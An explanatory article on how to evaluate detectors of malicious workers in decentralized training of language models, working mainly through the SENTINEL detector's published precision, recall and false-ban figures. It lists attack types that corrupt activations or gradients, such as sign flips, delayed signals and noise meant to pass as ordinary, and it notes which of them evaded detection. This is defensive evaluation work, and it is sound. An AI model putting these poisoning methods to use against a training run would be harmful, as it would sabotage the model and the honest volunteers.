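# Precision, recall and detection latency: how to evaluate detectors of malicious workers in distributed training

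## What a malicious worker can do, and what a detector decides

Distributed training means training one machine-learning model on many computers at once. Developers of large language models depend on it because no single machine has enough memory or speed. Most train inside a data centre, where one operator controls every machine. Some groups now train models over the internet on volunteers' computers, and the organiser cannot easily tell whether each machine has done its share of the arithmetic correctly.

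In distributed training, a worker is a machine that computes part of a training step and sends the result to others. A malicious worker, or attacker, deliberately sends false results. Much of the literature uses the broader term "Byzantine", which also covers machines that are merely broken. A detector is a procedure that decides which workers are malicious, usually so that the system can ban them for the rest of the run. It may ban an honest worker, miss an attacker, or catch an attacker only after the model has been harmed. Evaluating a detector largely means measuring these failures separately.

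### Two ways to split a training run

A training run consists of thousands of iterations, or steps. In each one, the model makes predictions on a batch of data, and the software measures the error and computes a gradient. The gradient describes how changing each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) would change the error. The software then moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error.

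Data parallelism splits the batch among workers. Each worker holds a complete copy of the model, computes the gradient on its own slice of the data and sends it to a central machine or directly to the other workers. Every copy then takes the same step, using the average of the gradients. The whole model has to fit on each worker, which rules out large models on home computers.

Pipeline parallelism splits the model into stages of a few consecutive layers, and each worker holds one stage. The first stage processes the data and passes its output, the activations, to the second, and so on until the last stage computes the error. Then, in reverse order, each stage receives from the next one a gradient with respect to its own activations, uses it to work out how to change its own parameters, and passes a gradient back to the previous stage. The messages between stages are therefore intermediate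 results, and every later computation builds on them.

Large runs combine the two methods, with several workers at each stage handling different slices of data. *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (2023) described pipeline parallelism as the main technique for decentralized training, and *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) calls the combination of pipelines and decentralized training well established. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin describes a public run in which Pluralis Research, a developer of software for such runs, trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters on more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards around the world.

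Open participation on that scale lets in false results. Some will come from faulty hardware. Participants will submit others deliberately, either to sabotage the training or to save effort. According to Snewin, random gradients take less work to produce than correct ones. The public run had only a weak safeguard against this, a check on the integrity of the workers' code.

Under data parallelism, a single attacker can ruin a run that relies on plain averaging. Suppose there are *n* workers and the honest workers' gradients add up to *S*. An attacker that knows *S* can send *nv* − *S* to make the average equal any *v* its operator chooses. An attacker that knows nothing can still send values so large that they swamp the rest. *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy, 2023) cites a more general early result that no linear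 way of combining gradients withstands even one adversarial worker.

A false activation in a pipeline affects every later stage, although there is no average between stages for an attacker to corrupt. Pluralis measured the harm by validation loss, the model's average prediction error on text held back from training. With no attackers and no defence, the loss ended at 3.82. When attackers sent zeros in place of their activations, it ended at 11.76, about what a model would score by guessing uniformly at random among the roughly 128,000 tokens of the Llama-3 vocabulary (the natural logarithm of 128,000 is 11.76). Attackers that sent zeros in place of the backward gradients did far less damage, and the loss ended at 3.94.

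Pluralis gives two reasons why false activations tend to do more damage than false gradients. Activations are orders of magnitude larger than the gradients, so there is more room to distort them. A false activation also corrupts the forward pass of every later stage and then the whole model's backward pass, whereas a false gradient only reaches the stages before it. This is only a tendency, since attackers that sent ones instead of zeros in the backward pass drove the loss to 10.63.

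### Limiting, recomputing, banning

The oldest defences don't try to identify malicious workers. They use robust aggregation, which replaces the mean of the workers' gradients with something less sensitive to outliers, such as the median. If five workers report the gradient of one parameter as 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 100, the last value pulls the mean up to 20.8, while the median is still 1.0. The trimmed mean, in the version that Konstantinidis and colleagues describe, averages only the values nearest the median, one parameter at a time. Krum keeps only the single gradient that lies closest to its nearest neighbours.

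Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2022), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, use a rule by the name of CenteredClip, which shows the logic well. It looks for the vector *x* that solves

Σ (gᵢ − x) · min(1, τ / ‖gᵢ − x‖) = 0,

where gᵢ is the gradient from worker *i* and τ is a fixed radius. Take away the "min" factor and the solution is the ordinary mean. With it, a worker further than τ from *x* pulls on the result with a force of exactly τ, however far out it lies.

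None of these rules labels a worker as malicious. The worker that sent 100 loses its influence on one parameter in one iteration and takes part in the next iteration as before. Because robust aggregation produces no list of suspects to compare with the true list of attackers, its precision and recall can't be calculated. Evaluators have to measure the outcome instead. Konstantinidis and colleagues, for example, measure the fraction of gradients still distorted after the defence is applied and the accuracy of the final model.

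A more direct defence is to recompute a worker's result and check whether it matches, but this takes extra computing time, sometimes a great deal. DRACO, one of the schemes that Konstantinidis and colleagues review, recovers exactly the result of an attack-free run, but it needs at least 2*q* + 1 workers on every task to withstand *q* attackers, which means at least seven workers per task for three attackers.

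Spot checks, as in the protocol of Gorbunov and colleagues, take less computation. After each step, a joint random draw picks a few workers as validators, and each validator repeats one other worker's gradient computation instead of doing its own. Attackers cannot predict the draw, so they cannot pick a safe moment to cheat. If a validator reports a discrepancy, all the other workers repeat the computation too, and the system bans either the worker that cheated or the validator that accused it falsely. The protocol also uses CenteredClip, and it needs both parts. Clipping bounds the damage of a single step, but without the checks an attacker could still do a little harm in every step.

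Detection in the narrower sense tries to identify malicious workers without repeating their work. The detector compares what each worker sends with what workers normally send, and bans a worker that strays too far or too often. Precision and recall apply here because the banned workers form a definite set that can be compared with the set of attackers. They also apply to recomputation when a failed check ends in a ban. Zeno and ByGARS, which Konstantinidis and colleagues also review, are borderline cases because they give each worker a score and use it to rank the worker or weight its contribution. To measure recall for such a method, an evaluator first has to choose a score below which a worker counts as caught.

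In pipelines, detection is useful because robust aggregation does not work on activations. The workers at one stage process different data, so their activations legitimately differ, and averaging them would make no sense. *Position* (Lu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) argues that the exchange of activations and their gradients could create safety issues of its own and needs its own methods of detection and defence. Pluralis describes the remedy of Lu and colleagues as duplication, with half of the workers repeating the work of the other half, and credits it with perfect precision and recall at half the speed (6,483 tokens per second against 12,966). However, Pluralis calls this comparison conceptual, so the perfect scores seem to be assumed for exact duplicates rather than measured in a run.

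### How SENTINEL reaches a ban

SENTINEL, which Pluralis Research published in March 2026, is a detector for pipelines that avoids duplicating work. It places trusted machines, called verifier nodes, between the stages, so that every activation and backward gradient passes through one. Real systems of this kind already have machines there, which Snewin calls trainers. They route data from stage to stage and need no graphics card. Pluralis wants the organiser to run them and, in one example, prices them at about 15 cents an hour, compared with $1.21 for a worker.

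In each iteration the procedure runs roughly as follows.

1. The verifier keeps a moving average of the signals at its stage, one for activations and one for gradients. The new average is β times the old one plus (1 − β) times the mean of the current signals. Pluralis sets β to 0.9 for activations and 0.8 for gradients, so the current iteration counts for 10% or 20% and older ones fade away gradually.

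2. It compares each worker's submission with the moving average from the iteration before, using four distance measures. Two of them, a normalised Euclidean distance and an absolute deviation, measure how far apart the numbers are. The sign-flip ratio is the share of numbers with the opposite sign. The sliced Wasserstein distance compares the overall distribution of values. Pluralis uses four because an attack that stands out on one measure may look ordinary on another.

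3. For each measure the verifier takes the distances from the last 100 iterations and finds their median and their interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the values. If a submission lies more than a certain multiple of that range from the median, on any of the four measures, it draws a flag. A flag is a judgement on one submission in one iteration. The software adjusts the multiple during the run, and that choice governs how many honest workers get into trouble.

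4. Each flag counts as one violation. Five violations lead to a permanent ban, and 100 clean steps in a row cancel one violation. If a deviation is about 100 times over the threshold, the ban follows at once.

5. The verifier tells the other verifiers which data the flagged worker has touched. Without this, honest workers further down the pipeline would draw flags too, since they compute correctly from a false input and get a strange result. On the way back, the verifiers replace the affected gradients with the moving average, and they leave tainted signals out of the average itself.

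The memory in step 1 matters a lot. Pluralis also tested a version without it (β = 0), which compares each worker only with the current iteration's average. Against attackers that sent outdated activations, this version banned every attacker, but more than three-quarters of its bans were of honest workers, and the model's final loss was 6.25.

The one exception to this procedure is when SENTINEL flags more than half of the remaining workers at a stage in the same iteration. It then drops the flags and treats the event as a natural shift in the data. This is sensible as long as most workers at every stage are honest, which is the scheme's central assumption. If that assumption fails, SENTINEL treats an attack by a coordinated majority as a natural shift.

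SENTINEL also doesn't check the parameter gradients that workers at each stage average among themselves, as in ordinary data parallelism, so an attacker can send false gradients there too. Pluralis relies on robust aggregation to protect that exchange. It ran SENTINEL with Krum and with Bulyan, a related rule, and reports that neither rule significantly affected the model's convergence.

### The standard experiment

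Most of the published figures come from one setup. The model is a small Llama-3 with about 0.6 billion parameters and 16 layers. Each layer is a stage with 8 workers, for a total of 128, which Pluralis simulated on a few servers with data-centre graphics cards. Each run lasts 5,000 steps on C4, FineWeb or OpenWebText, which are collections of web text. A separate, shorter test used 128 rented machines without direct connections to one another.

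Two simplifications favour the detector. First, all workers are honest for the first 1,000 steps, while SENTINEL builds its averages and thresholds. Pluralis defends this as common practice, since organisers often start a run on their own machines and open it to the public once it is stable, but it leaves attacks in the first fifth of the run untested. Second, the workers that hold the first layer and the last two layers are honest throughout, because an attacker there could corrupt the input text or the correct answers, and a verifier in the middle of the pipeline would have nothing reliable to compare with.

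That leaves 13 stages, or 104 workers, under test. In the basic experiments, 2 of the 8 workers at each stage (25%) are malicious, and only a quarter of the attackers become active at a time. In harder tests, 3 of the 8 (37.5%) are malicious.

Pluralis gives only percentages, so the number of attackers has to be inferred. At 37.5% it should be 13 × 3 = 39, which fits the published recall of 92.3% on C4, since 36 out of 39 is 92.3%. At 25% it should be 13 × 2 = 26, but the published figures fit 24 better. For example, a recall of 79.2% is 19 out of 24, and no whole number out of 26 gives it. The most likely explanation is that attackers start in groups of six, as the captions to the loss curves indicate. Four groups make 24, and the remaining two workers would never have attacked.

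The attacks fall into a few families, and an attacker can apply each of them to activations or to backward gradients:

- Constant signals: the worker sends all zeros or all ones.
- Random signals: the worker sends random numbers in place of its result.
- Flipped signs: the worker reverses the sign of its whole result, or of a random 1, 10 or 30% of it.
- Delayed signals: the worker sends a genuine result from 100 steps earlier.
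- Noisy or shifted signals: the worker adds an offset to its true result, or adds "invisible" noise, meant to pass for ordinary variation.

Some attacks are much easier to detect than others, and their names are a poor guide to which. In experiments on C4, SENTINEL banned every attacker that added "invisible" noise to its activations, taking about six or seven iterations on average. In the same experiments, it banned none of the attackers that flipped the signs of gradients.

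Pluralis reports five measures for the basic attacks, including precision, recall, F1 and detection speed. Precision is the share of banned workers that were malicious, so low precision means that the detector bans honest workers. Recall is the share of malicious workers that the detector banned. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower of the two. Detection speed is the average number of iterations between the start of a worker's malicious behaviour and its ban. Lower values are better, so "detection latency" is a clearer term.

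Validation loss, the fifth measure, describes the model rather than the detector. A loss of 3.8 may be good or bad depending on the model, the data and the length of the run, so Pluralis compares the loss with that of a clean run, which is the same training without attackers.

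## Decide what counts as a detection, then compute precision and recall

Precision, recall and F1 all come from the same four counts. To get them, an evaluator has to know which workers were malicious. An experimenter knows this because they chose those workers, but the organiser of a public run does not. Published values of precision and recall therefore come from staged attacks.

Each worker belongs in one of four boxes:

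| | The detector bans it | The detector leaves it in |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious worker | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN): a missed attacker |
| Honest worker | false positive (FP): a false ban | true negative (TN) |

Federated learning is a form of data parallelism in which every worker trains on its own private data and a central machine averages the results. Al Mallah, Badu-Marfo and Farooq (2021), in *On the Initial Behavior Monitoring Issues in Federated Learning*, give an example with 12 malicious and 10 honest workers. The detector flags 8 workers as malicious, 5 of them correctly, so there are 5 true positives, 3 false positives, 7 false negatives and 7 true negatives.

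| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 5/8 = 62.5% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 5/12 = 41.7% |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 3/10 = 30.0% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all workers | 12/22 = 54.5% |
| F1 | 2·TP / (2·TP + FN + FP) | 10/20 = 50.0% |
| F2 | 5·TP / (5·TP + 4·FN + FP) | 25/56 = 44.6% |

Precision and the false-positive rate both depend on the number of false bans but divide by different totals. Here the 3 false bans are 37.5% of all bans and 30% of all honest workers. An organiser deciding whether to believe a particular ban needs the precision, while a volunteer deciding whether to join needs the false-positive rate. The 37.5% (1 minus precision) is called the false discovery rate, and statisticians have methods for keeping it under a chosen limit. The false discovery rate changes with the share of attackers even when the detector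 stays the same.

The example's 62.5% is only modestly better than chance. More than half of the workers are malicious, so a random pick of 8 workers would include about 4.4 malicious ones on average, compared with the detector's 5.

Accuracy is the share of all workers that the detector judges correctly. Al Mallah and colleagues warn that accuracy can mislead when attackers are rare. With 2 attackers among 100 workers, a detector that never bans anyone has an accuracy of 98% and a recall of zero.

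With *P* for precision and *R* for recall, F1 is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). It belongs to a family of scores with an adjustable weight β:

F_β = (1 + β²)·P·R / (β²·P + R)

A β above 1 favours recall. In terms of counts, the same score is

F_β = (1 + β²)·TP / ((1 + β²)·TP + β²·FN + FP),

so each missed attacker weighs β² times as much as a false ban. Al Mallah and colleagues use β = 2, which makes one miss as costly as four false bans. True negatives don't appear in the formula at all, so no F score depends on how many honest workers the detector left alone.

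### Submissions, rounds and workers

The example counts workers, but a detector makes many more judgements than there are workers. An evaluator could count every submission, every worker in every round, or every worker once over the whole run, and the same detector can have very different precision and recall depending on the choice.

*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026), the Pluralis Research paper on that detector, counts workers over the whole run. In its basic experiments, each worker sends one activation and one gradient per iteration. In the test on rented machines, however, each iteration covered 512 text sequences in portions of 4. The 8 workers at each stage shared the 128 portions, so each worker submitted an average of 16 activations before each model step, and each activation could be flagged.

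Suppose a detector flags one in five of an attacker's malicious submissions. Recall is 20% when counted by submission. But SENTINEL bans a worker after five violations, which would take about 25 iterations on average, so an attacker that keeps going is almost certain to be banned, and recall counted by worker is close to 100%.

For honest workers the effect runs the other way. SENTINEL's software adjusts its thresholds to hold the rate of false flags near a target, which for activations in the standard 0.6-billion-parameter model is 0.0001, or one honest submission in 10,000. After the 1,000-step warm-up, 4,000 steps remain. If false flags are independent, an honest worker has a 67% chance (0.9999⁴⁰⁰⁰) of finishing those steps without a flag, so about 33% of honest workers would be flagged at least once. The target applies to each of the four distance measures separately, so the real share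 could be higher. An evaluator who counted every flagged worker as a detection would record dozens of false positives in a run of this size, although almost none of those workers would come close to five violations.

The target for gradients is ten times looser, so by the same arithmetic 98% of honest workers would be flagged at least once over the run, and about 37% would be flagged five or more times. The rule that 100 clean steps cancel one violation protects them, because their flags would be about 1,000 steps apart.

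This arithmetic shows why a flag should not count as a detection, but we can't use it to predict the number of false bans. Under attack, SENTINEL bans far more honest workers than it would if false flags were independent. False flags must therefore cluster, perhaps because corrupted signals distort the moving average or reach honest workers further down the pipeline before a verifier detects them.

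Counting by worker also requires a rule for who is malicious. In one of the attacks that Al Mallah and colleagues test, a compromised worker switches between attacking and behaving from round to round. Flagging it in a round in which it behaves is wrong for that round, even though banning it would be right. The rule also matters for SENTINEL's basic runs, where the published recall seems to leave out the 2 of 26 malicious workers that apparently never attacked. Leaving them out is reasonable, because no detector can find an attacker that has done nothing. If they were included, a detector that caught every active attacker would have a recall of only 92%.

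When the penalty is a permanent ban, it makes sense to count each worker once. A filter that only drops one update and keeps no record of it needs its detections counted by round.

### From percentages back to workers

Dolatabadi and colleagues publish percentages without the counts behind them, but readers can often work out the counts. Their mixed-attack run on C4, in which each attacker was assigned a random attack, had a precision of 83.7% and a recall of 92.3%.

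1. The recall corresponds to 36 of the 39 attackers, so SENTINEL missed 3.
2. If 36 is 83.7% of all bans, there were 43 bans.
3. The remaining 7 bans hit honest workers.

The four counts give an F1 of 72/82, or 87.8%, which matches the published value. There were 13 × 5 = 65 honest workers at the 13 stages under test, so the false-positive rate was 7/65, or 10.8%. The paper does not list this rate, but it matters to volunteers because about one honest worker in nine lost its place in a single run. The same method works for the other two datasets.

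| Mixed attacks, 39 attackers | Attackers banned | Attackers missed | Honest workers banned | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 36 | 3 | 7 | 87.8% | 90.5% |
| FineWeb | 36 | 3 | 8 | 86.7% | 90.0% |
| OpenWebText | 34 | 5 | 3 | 89.5% | 88.1% |

The F1 scores for C4 and FineWeb differ by about one percentage point, and the whole difference comes from a single honest worker wrongly flagged as malicious.

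Such reconstructions require knowing the number of attackers, which can't be worked out from a recall of 100%. For example, the version of SENTINEL without memory had a precision of 23.08% and a recall of 100%. These figures fit 24 attackers among 104 bans, which would mean the detector banned every worker under test, but they also fit 18 attackers among 78 bans.

The number of attackers can also differ between rows of one table. When Dolatabadi and colleagues tested SENTINEL's four distance measures one at a time, all four recall values were consistent with 36 attackers and none with 39. The row for the complete detector, printed underneath for comparison, comes from the run with 39. For the largest model, with about 4 billion parameters, the expected number of attackers is 57, but no whole numbers up to 57 reproduce both the published precision of 94.9% and the recall of 68.6%. Printing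 the four counts would have resolved these ambiguities without taking up more space.

### Missed attackers against false bans

The ranking of the three mixed-attack runs depends on β. The OpenWebText run ranks first by F1 because it had the fewest total errors (8, compared with 10 and 11 for the other two), but last by F2 because it had the most missed attackers.

Al Mallah and colleagues strongly favor recall. They consider it "not that bad" to remove some honest workers, but they think the detector must remove almost all of the malicious ones because the central machine averages whatever remains. This argument is strong for plain averaging, where one remaining attacker can be enough to ruin the model.

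The paper's experiments give less support to the claim that recall matters more than precision. In them, a model learned to recognise handwritten digits with 10 workers under a steady attack, and the detector started immediately, after 10 iterations or after 40. At iteration 58 the model's accuracy was 72%, 82% and 78% respectively, compared with 75% with no detector. Recall was higher than precision at almost every iteration when the detector started after 10, and precision was usually higher in the other two runs. The paper treats this as confirmation that recall matters more. But the start time changed along with the balance between precision and recall, and either could have caused the difference in accuracy. The F2 scores for an immediate start and a start after 10 iterations were also very close, although the models' accuracy differed by ten percentage points.

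A more basic problem with using this experiment to measure the harm of a false ban is that all 10 workers held copies of the same training data, so the model lost no information when an honest worker was banned. In real federated learning, an honest worker may hold data that no other worker has. Its updates are then likely to look unusual, which makes the worker especially likely to be banned by mistake.

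False bans have different consequences in pipeline training. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that bans need not slow down a large public run, because volunteers come and go anyway and the software sends work to whoever is free. That seems right as long as every stage has spare workers. But they also imagine paying participants for their contributions, and then a falsely banned volunteer would lose income. False bans can also weaken security, because SENTINEL depends on an honest majority at every stage. If a stage has 3 malicious and 5 honest workers, two false bans leave 3 of each, and the honest majority is gone.

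On FineWeb, when attackers flipped the signs of a random 10% of their activations, SENTINEL had a recall of 100% and a precision of 51.1%. It banned all 24 attackers, but also 23 honest workers, more than a quarter of the honest workers under test. There was no visible harm to the model, whose final validation loss was 3.829, against 3.818 in a run with SENTINEL on and no attack. F2 for this run is 83.9%, which looks good even though SENTINEL banned nearly as many honest workers as attackers.

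The other result comes from the test of single distance measures. With only the sliced Wasserstein distance, recall rose to 94.4%, slightly above that of the complete detector, while precision fell to 40.0%. The detector banned 34 of 36 attackers along with 51 honest workers. This time the loss ended at 6.33, compared with 3.83 for the complete detector, so anyone choosing between the two by recall alone would have picked the version with the higher loss. These figures don't show whether the 51 false bans, the two missed attackers or slow bans did the damage.

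I would not settle on a value of β before knowing what a false ban costs in the system at hand.

### Precision in a run without attackers

A clean run has no malicious workers. If the detector also bans nobody, precision and recall are both 0/0, which is undefined. Dolatabadi and colleagues nevertheless report 100% precision, recall and F1 for their clean runs on all three datasets.

SENTINEL probably banned no honest workers, since a single false ban would have made precision 0/1, or zero. That is a good result, but the right measure of it is the false-positive rate, 0 out of 128 workers. A reader who sees "100% recall" may think that the detector found every attacker, when there were none to find. Including this row in an average of the table's scores would also raise the average, even though the row contains no detections.

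The opposite convention appears further down the same table. Where SENTINEL caught none of the attackers that flipped gradient signs on C4, the table lists a precision of 0%. If SENTINEL banned nobody, precision is 0/0 again, this time reported as the worst possible score. If it banned honest workers, 0% is correct. The difference matters to the people who own the machines, but the reported figure is the same in both cases. Using a dash for undefined values and listing the number of false bans beside it would remove the ambiguity.

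### Bans that hit an attacker by chance

A detector that bans enough workers will ban some attackers even if it cannot tell attackers from honest workers, and those bans count as successes in its recall.

This seems to have happened on OpenWebText, when attackers flipped the signs of a random 1% of their gradients. Precision was 12.1% and recall 16.7%, which implies that SENTINEL banned 4 of 24 attackers and 29 honest workers. That is about 37% of the 78 honest workers at the stages under test, more than twice the rate for attackers. If some of the false bans were at the protected stages, where every worker is honest, the rate for honest workers would still be at least 28%. Banning 33 of the 104 workers at random would have caught between 7 and 8 attackers on average.

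The detection times also suggest this. SENTINEL usually bans an obvious attacker within six or seven iterations, but the published average here is 1,516.33. An average ending in .33 is possible for three whole numbers but not for four. SENTINEL may have banned the fourth attacker before it started to attack, which would make that ban an accident. When attackers flipped 10% of the signs instead, the percentages imply that SENTINEL banned 1 attacker and 18 honest workers.

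SENTINEL apparently banned nobody in the clean run, so the attack itself must have disrupted the detector and led it to ban honest workers. The clean run is therefore not a useful baseline. Recall should instead be compared with the false-positive rate among honest workers in the same run, and it counts as evidence of detection only if it is well above that rate. In the mixed-attack run on C4, recall was 92.3% and the false-positive rate was 10.8%, so SENTINEL could clearly tell attackers from honest workers.

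High recall needs this check as well. In a test with a 1.2-billion-parameter model and 64 workers, attackers sent activations from 100 steps earlier, and SENTINEL reached 100% recall with 37.5% precision. The test covered five stages, each with 3 malicious and 5 honest workers, for a total of 15 attackers and 25 honest workers. A detector that banned all 40 would have had the same scores. Dolatabadi and colleagues acknowledge that the number of false positives in this test needs to come down.

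### What other papers report

Papers on detection report different subsets of these measures, so their results often can't be compared. *TinyGuard* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for federated learning that reduces each update to a few statistics, such as its overall size and the share of values near zero. The detector drops updates whose statistics are too far from the median. It keeps no record of earlier rounds, so it never permanently bans a worker.

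The abstract reports a detection precision of about 0.80 for 50 to 150 workers and a model accuracy of up to 95% under attack, but no recall. If there were 20 attackers, a precision of 0.80 could mean that the detector caught all of them and mistakenly dropped 5 honest workers, or that it caught only 4 and mistakenly dropped 1 honest worker. The model's accuracy doesn't show which happened, because the missed attackers may have been too weak to do much harm.

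Mahdavi and colleagues also write that TinyGuard behaves identically to ordinary averaging when there are no attackers. Their formula makes this doubtful. TinyGuard drops an update if the update's distance from the centre exceeds the median distance by more than λ times the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread, and λ is typically between 2 and 3. If the distances followed a bell curve, TinyGuard would drop between 2% and 9% of honest updates in every round. The effect on the model may be too small to notice, but precision in a round without attackers would be zero because every dropped update would be honest.

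Papers on older detectors for federated learning reported other combinations of metrics. For FLDetector, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reported accuracy, the false-positive rate and the false-negative rate. The false-negative rate is 1 minus recall, so a reader who knows the number of attackers can recover the counts of true and false positives and negatives. Gabrielli and colleagues (2023) reported precision and recall for FLANDERS. A reader can calculate F1 from these two metrics, but also needs the numbers of malicious and honest workers to calculate the false-positive rate.

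Summary claims need checking against the individual results. Dolatabadi and colleagues report consistently high F1 scores above 90% in their introduction, but scores above 85% in their conclusion. Of the 24 basic attacks on C4, 8 had an F1 below 90%, including 4 with an F1 of zero.

Even the word "accuracy" means different things in different papers. FLDetector's accuracy is the share of workers that the detector judged correctly. TinyGuard's 95% accuracy is the share of test examples that the trained model classified correctly. Dolatabadi and colleagues report a "detection accuracy" of around 80% for SENTINEL with their largest model, but the matching figure in their table is an F1 of 79.6%.

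## Choose the share of attackers and the number of runs

Anyone who stages an attack must choose how many workers are malicious. Precision and F1 depend on that number, even if the detector's true and false positive rates stay the same.

Let *p* be the share of attackers, *R* the recall and *F* the false-positive rate. Out of all workers, the detector correctly bans a fraction *pR* and wrongly bans a fraction (1 − *p*)*F*, so

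precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)·F).

SENTINEL's mixed-attack run on C4 had a recall of 92.3%. It banned 7 of 65 honest workers, or 10.8%, and 37.5% of the workers under test were malicious. If both rates stay the same and only the share changes, the formula gives these results:

| Share of attackers | Attackers banned per 1,000 workers | Honest workers banned per 1,000 workers | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
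| 37.5% | 346 | 67 | 84% | 88% |
| 25% | 231 | 81 | 74% | 82% |
| 10% | 92 | 97 | 49% | 64% |
| 1% | 9 | 107 | 8% | 15% |

A ban multiplies the odds that a worker is malicious by *R*/*F*, which is about 8.6 here. At an attacker share of 37.5%, the odds start at 3 to 5 and rise to about 5 to 1. At 1%, they start at 1 to 99 and rise to only about 1 to 12. To reach 90% precision at a 1% share with the same recall, the detector could ban only about one honest worker in 1,000.

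### The base-rate fallacy

People tend to judge an alarm by the detector's error rates and forget how rare the event is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 99 of the 100 sick ones test positive, but so do 9,999 healthy ones, so a person who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

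Axelsson was writing about software that searches a computer system's records for signs of a break-in. He imagined a small site with a million records a day, of which 20 come from intruders. If the software catches all 20 and raises a false alarm on one in 100,000 harmless records, about two-thirds of its alarms are genuine. If it raises a false alarm on one in 1,000, only about 2% are genuine, and Axelsson expected that nobody would respond to them.

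Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that the field still had no clear understanding of how low a "low" false-alarm rate has to be. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector of malicious commands that produced far more false positives than its developers expected. They later attributed this to the base rate, and they advise accepting the false positives and having human analysts sift through them. SENTINEL's bans are automatic and permanent, so that remedy isn't available to a volunteer whose machine it bans by mistake.

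*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* is closer to the problem of banning workers, because its base rate is the proportion of hackers among users. It proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise between acting on every alarm and ignoring them all. SENTINEL's requirement of five violations has a similar purpose.

### When attackers cause the false alarms

The figures for lower shares assume that recall and the false-positive rate stay fixed. Siblini et al. (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, explain why this is often reasonable. Each rate is calculated from only one of the two groups, so removing half of the positive cases at random lowers precision but does not change either rate. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) shows how to recalculate precision and F scores for a different ratio.

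This works for a detector that judges each case separately, but SENTINEL compares workers with a shared average. An attacker that escapes detection shifts that average, and its false activations also reach honest workers further down the pipeline. The danger is greater in systems that send each portion of data to whichever worker is free. Dolatabadi and colleagues warn that one undetected attacker in such a system could corrupt the averages of all the verifiers and lead them to flag every honest worker at a stage. Undetected attackers may explain the seven false bans on C4, since the clean run apparently had none.

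If false bans are proportional to the number of attackers, at 7 for every 39, precision would stay at 84% with fewer attackers. So with a 1% share of attackers, precision could be 8% or 84% depending on the assumption, and only runs with few attackers can show which is closer.

Dolatabadi and colleagues say that detection accuracy approaches 100% when a smaller share of workers is malicious, but the graph they cite varies the fraction of attackers that attack together rather than the share of workers that are malicious.

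An evaluation should report the share of workers that are malicious separately from the share that attack at the same time. In the basic experiments, 25% of the workers were malicious, but they apparently started attacking six at a time, which is about 6% of the 104 workers under test. In a set of longer runs, half of the workers at each stage were malicious, which violates SENTINEL's assumption of an honest majority, but only one worker attacked in each round.

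### A detector that bans everyone

An F1 score means little without the score of a detector that knows nothing. The simplest one bans everyone. Its recall is 1 and its precision equals *p*, so

F1 = 2p / (1 + p).

When 37.5% of the workers are attackers, banning everyone gives an F1 of 54.5%. The general formula in *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) gives the same result for a test that is positive for everybody. If *p* is the share of attackers, banning a random fraction *q* of the workers gives an F1 of about 2*pq* / (*p* + *q*). This rises with *q*, so random banning scores highest when it bans everyone.

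Two of SENTINEL's published results equal this baseline. Against delayed activations in the 1.2-billion-parameter model, SENTINEL had a precision of 37.5%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 54.5%. The version without a moving average had a precision of 23.08%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 37.5%, the same scores as a detector that bans all 104 workers under test when 24 of them are attackers.

We inferred from the percentages that SENTINEL banned everyone, and there are reasons to doubt it. In the first case, some of the false bans may have hit honest workers at the three protected stages, and the false-positive rate could then be as low as 25 out of 49, or 51%. The model's final loss was also close to that of a clean run, which would be surprising with five empty stages. In the second case, fewer bans would fit the percentages equally well. SENTINEL also drops flags that hit most of a stage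 at once, which should have protected the last worker at each stage. Either way, the scores from these runs are no evidence that the detector could tell attackers from honest workers.

Other results come close to the baseline of banning everyone. When Dolatabadi and colleagues tested the distance measures one at a time, the sign-flip ratio had an F1 of 56.6% and the sliced Wasserstein distance 56.2%. Banning everyone would have scored between 51% and 55%, depending on whether the run had 36 or 39 attackers. For the sign-flip ratio, the percentages imply about 40 false bans, which is worse than an F1 of 56.6% suggests.

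However, a detector can be useful even if its F1 is below the baseline. In a test with 256 workers where some attackers added an offset to their activations, SENTINEL had a precision of 100% but a recall of 25.6%, so its F1 was only 40.8%. This corresponds to catching 20 of 78 attackers with no false bans, which most organisers would surely prefer to banning everyone. The difference *R* − *F* is a better check here. It is zero on average for any detector that bans at random, and was 25.6 percentage points in this test.

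To compare F1 scores from experiments with different shares, an evaluator can recalculate them for a common share π. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper on controlling language models, uses a "calibrated F1" of this kind:

F1 at share π = 2R / (2R + F·(1 − π)/π + 1 − R)

*What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* (2025) gives a "skew-insensitive" version of F1, 2*R* / (*R* + *F* + 1), which doesn't include the share of attackers. It is the same formula with π set to 50%. For the mixed-attack run on C4 it gives 90.9%, higher than the published 87.8%, because 50% is an even larger share of attackers than 37.5%. Setting π close to the share the organiser expects would be more useful. Both versions assume that *R* and *F* don't change with the share.

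### Shares in experiments and in practice

Dolatabadi and colleagues list the shares of attackers in eight earlier papers on Byzantine workers, which range from 18.75% to 47.37%. Banning every worker would give an F1 of 31.6% at the lowest share and 64.3% at the highest, so a detector with an F1 of 60% would be much better than banning every worker at the lowest share but worse at the highest.

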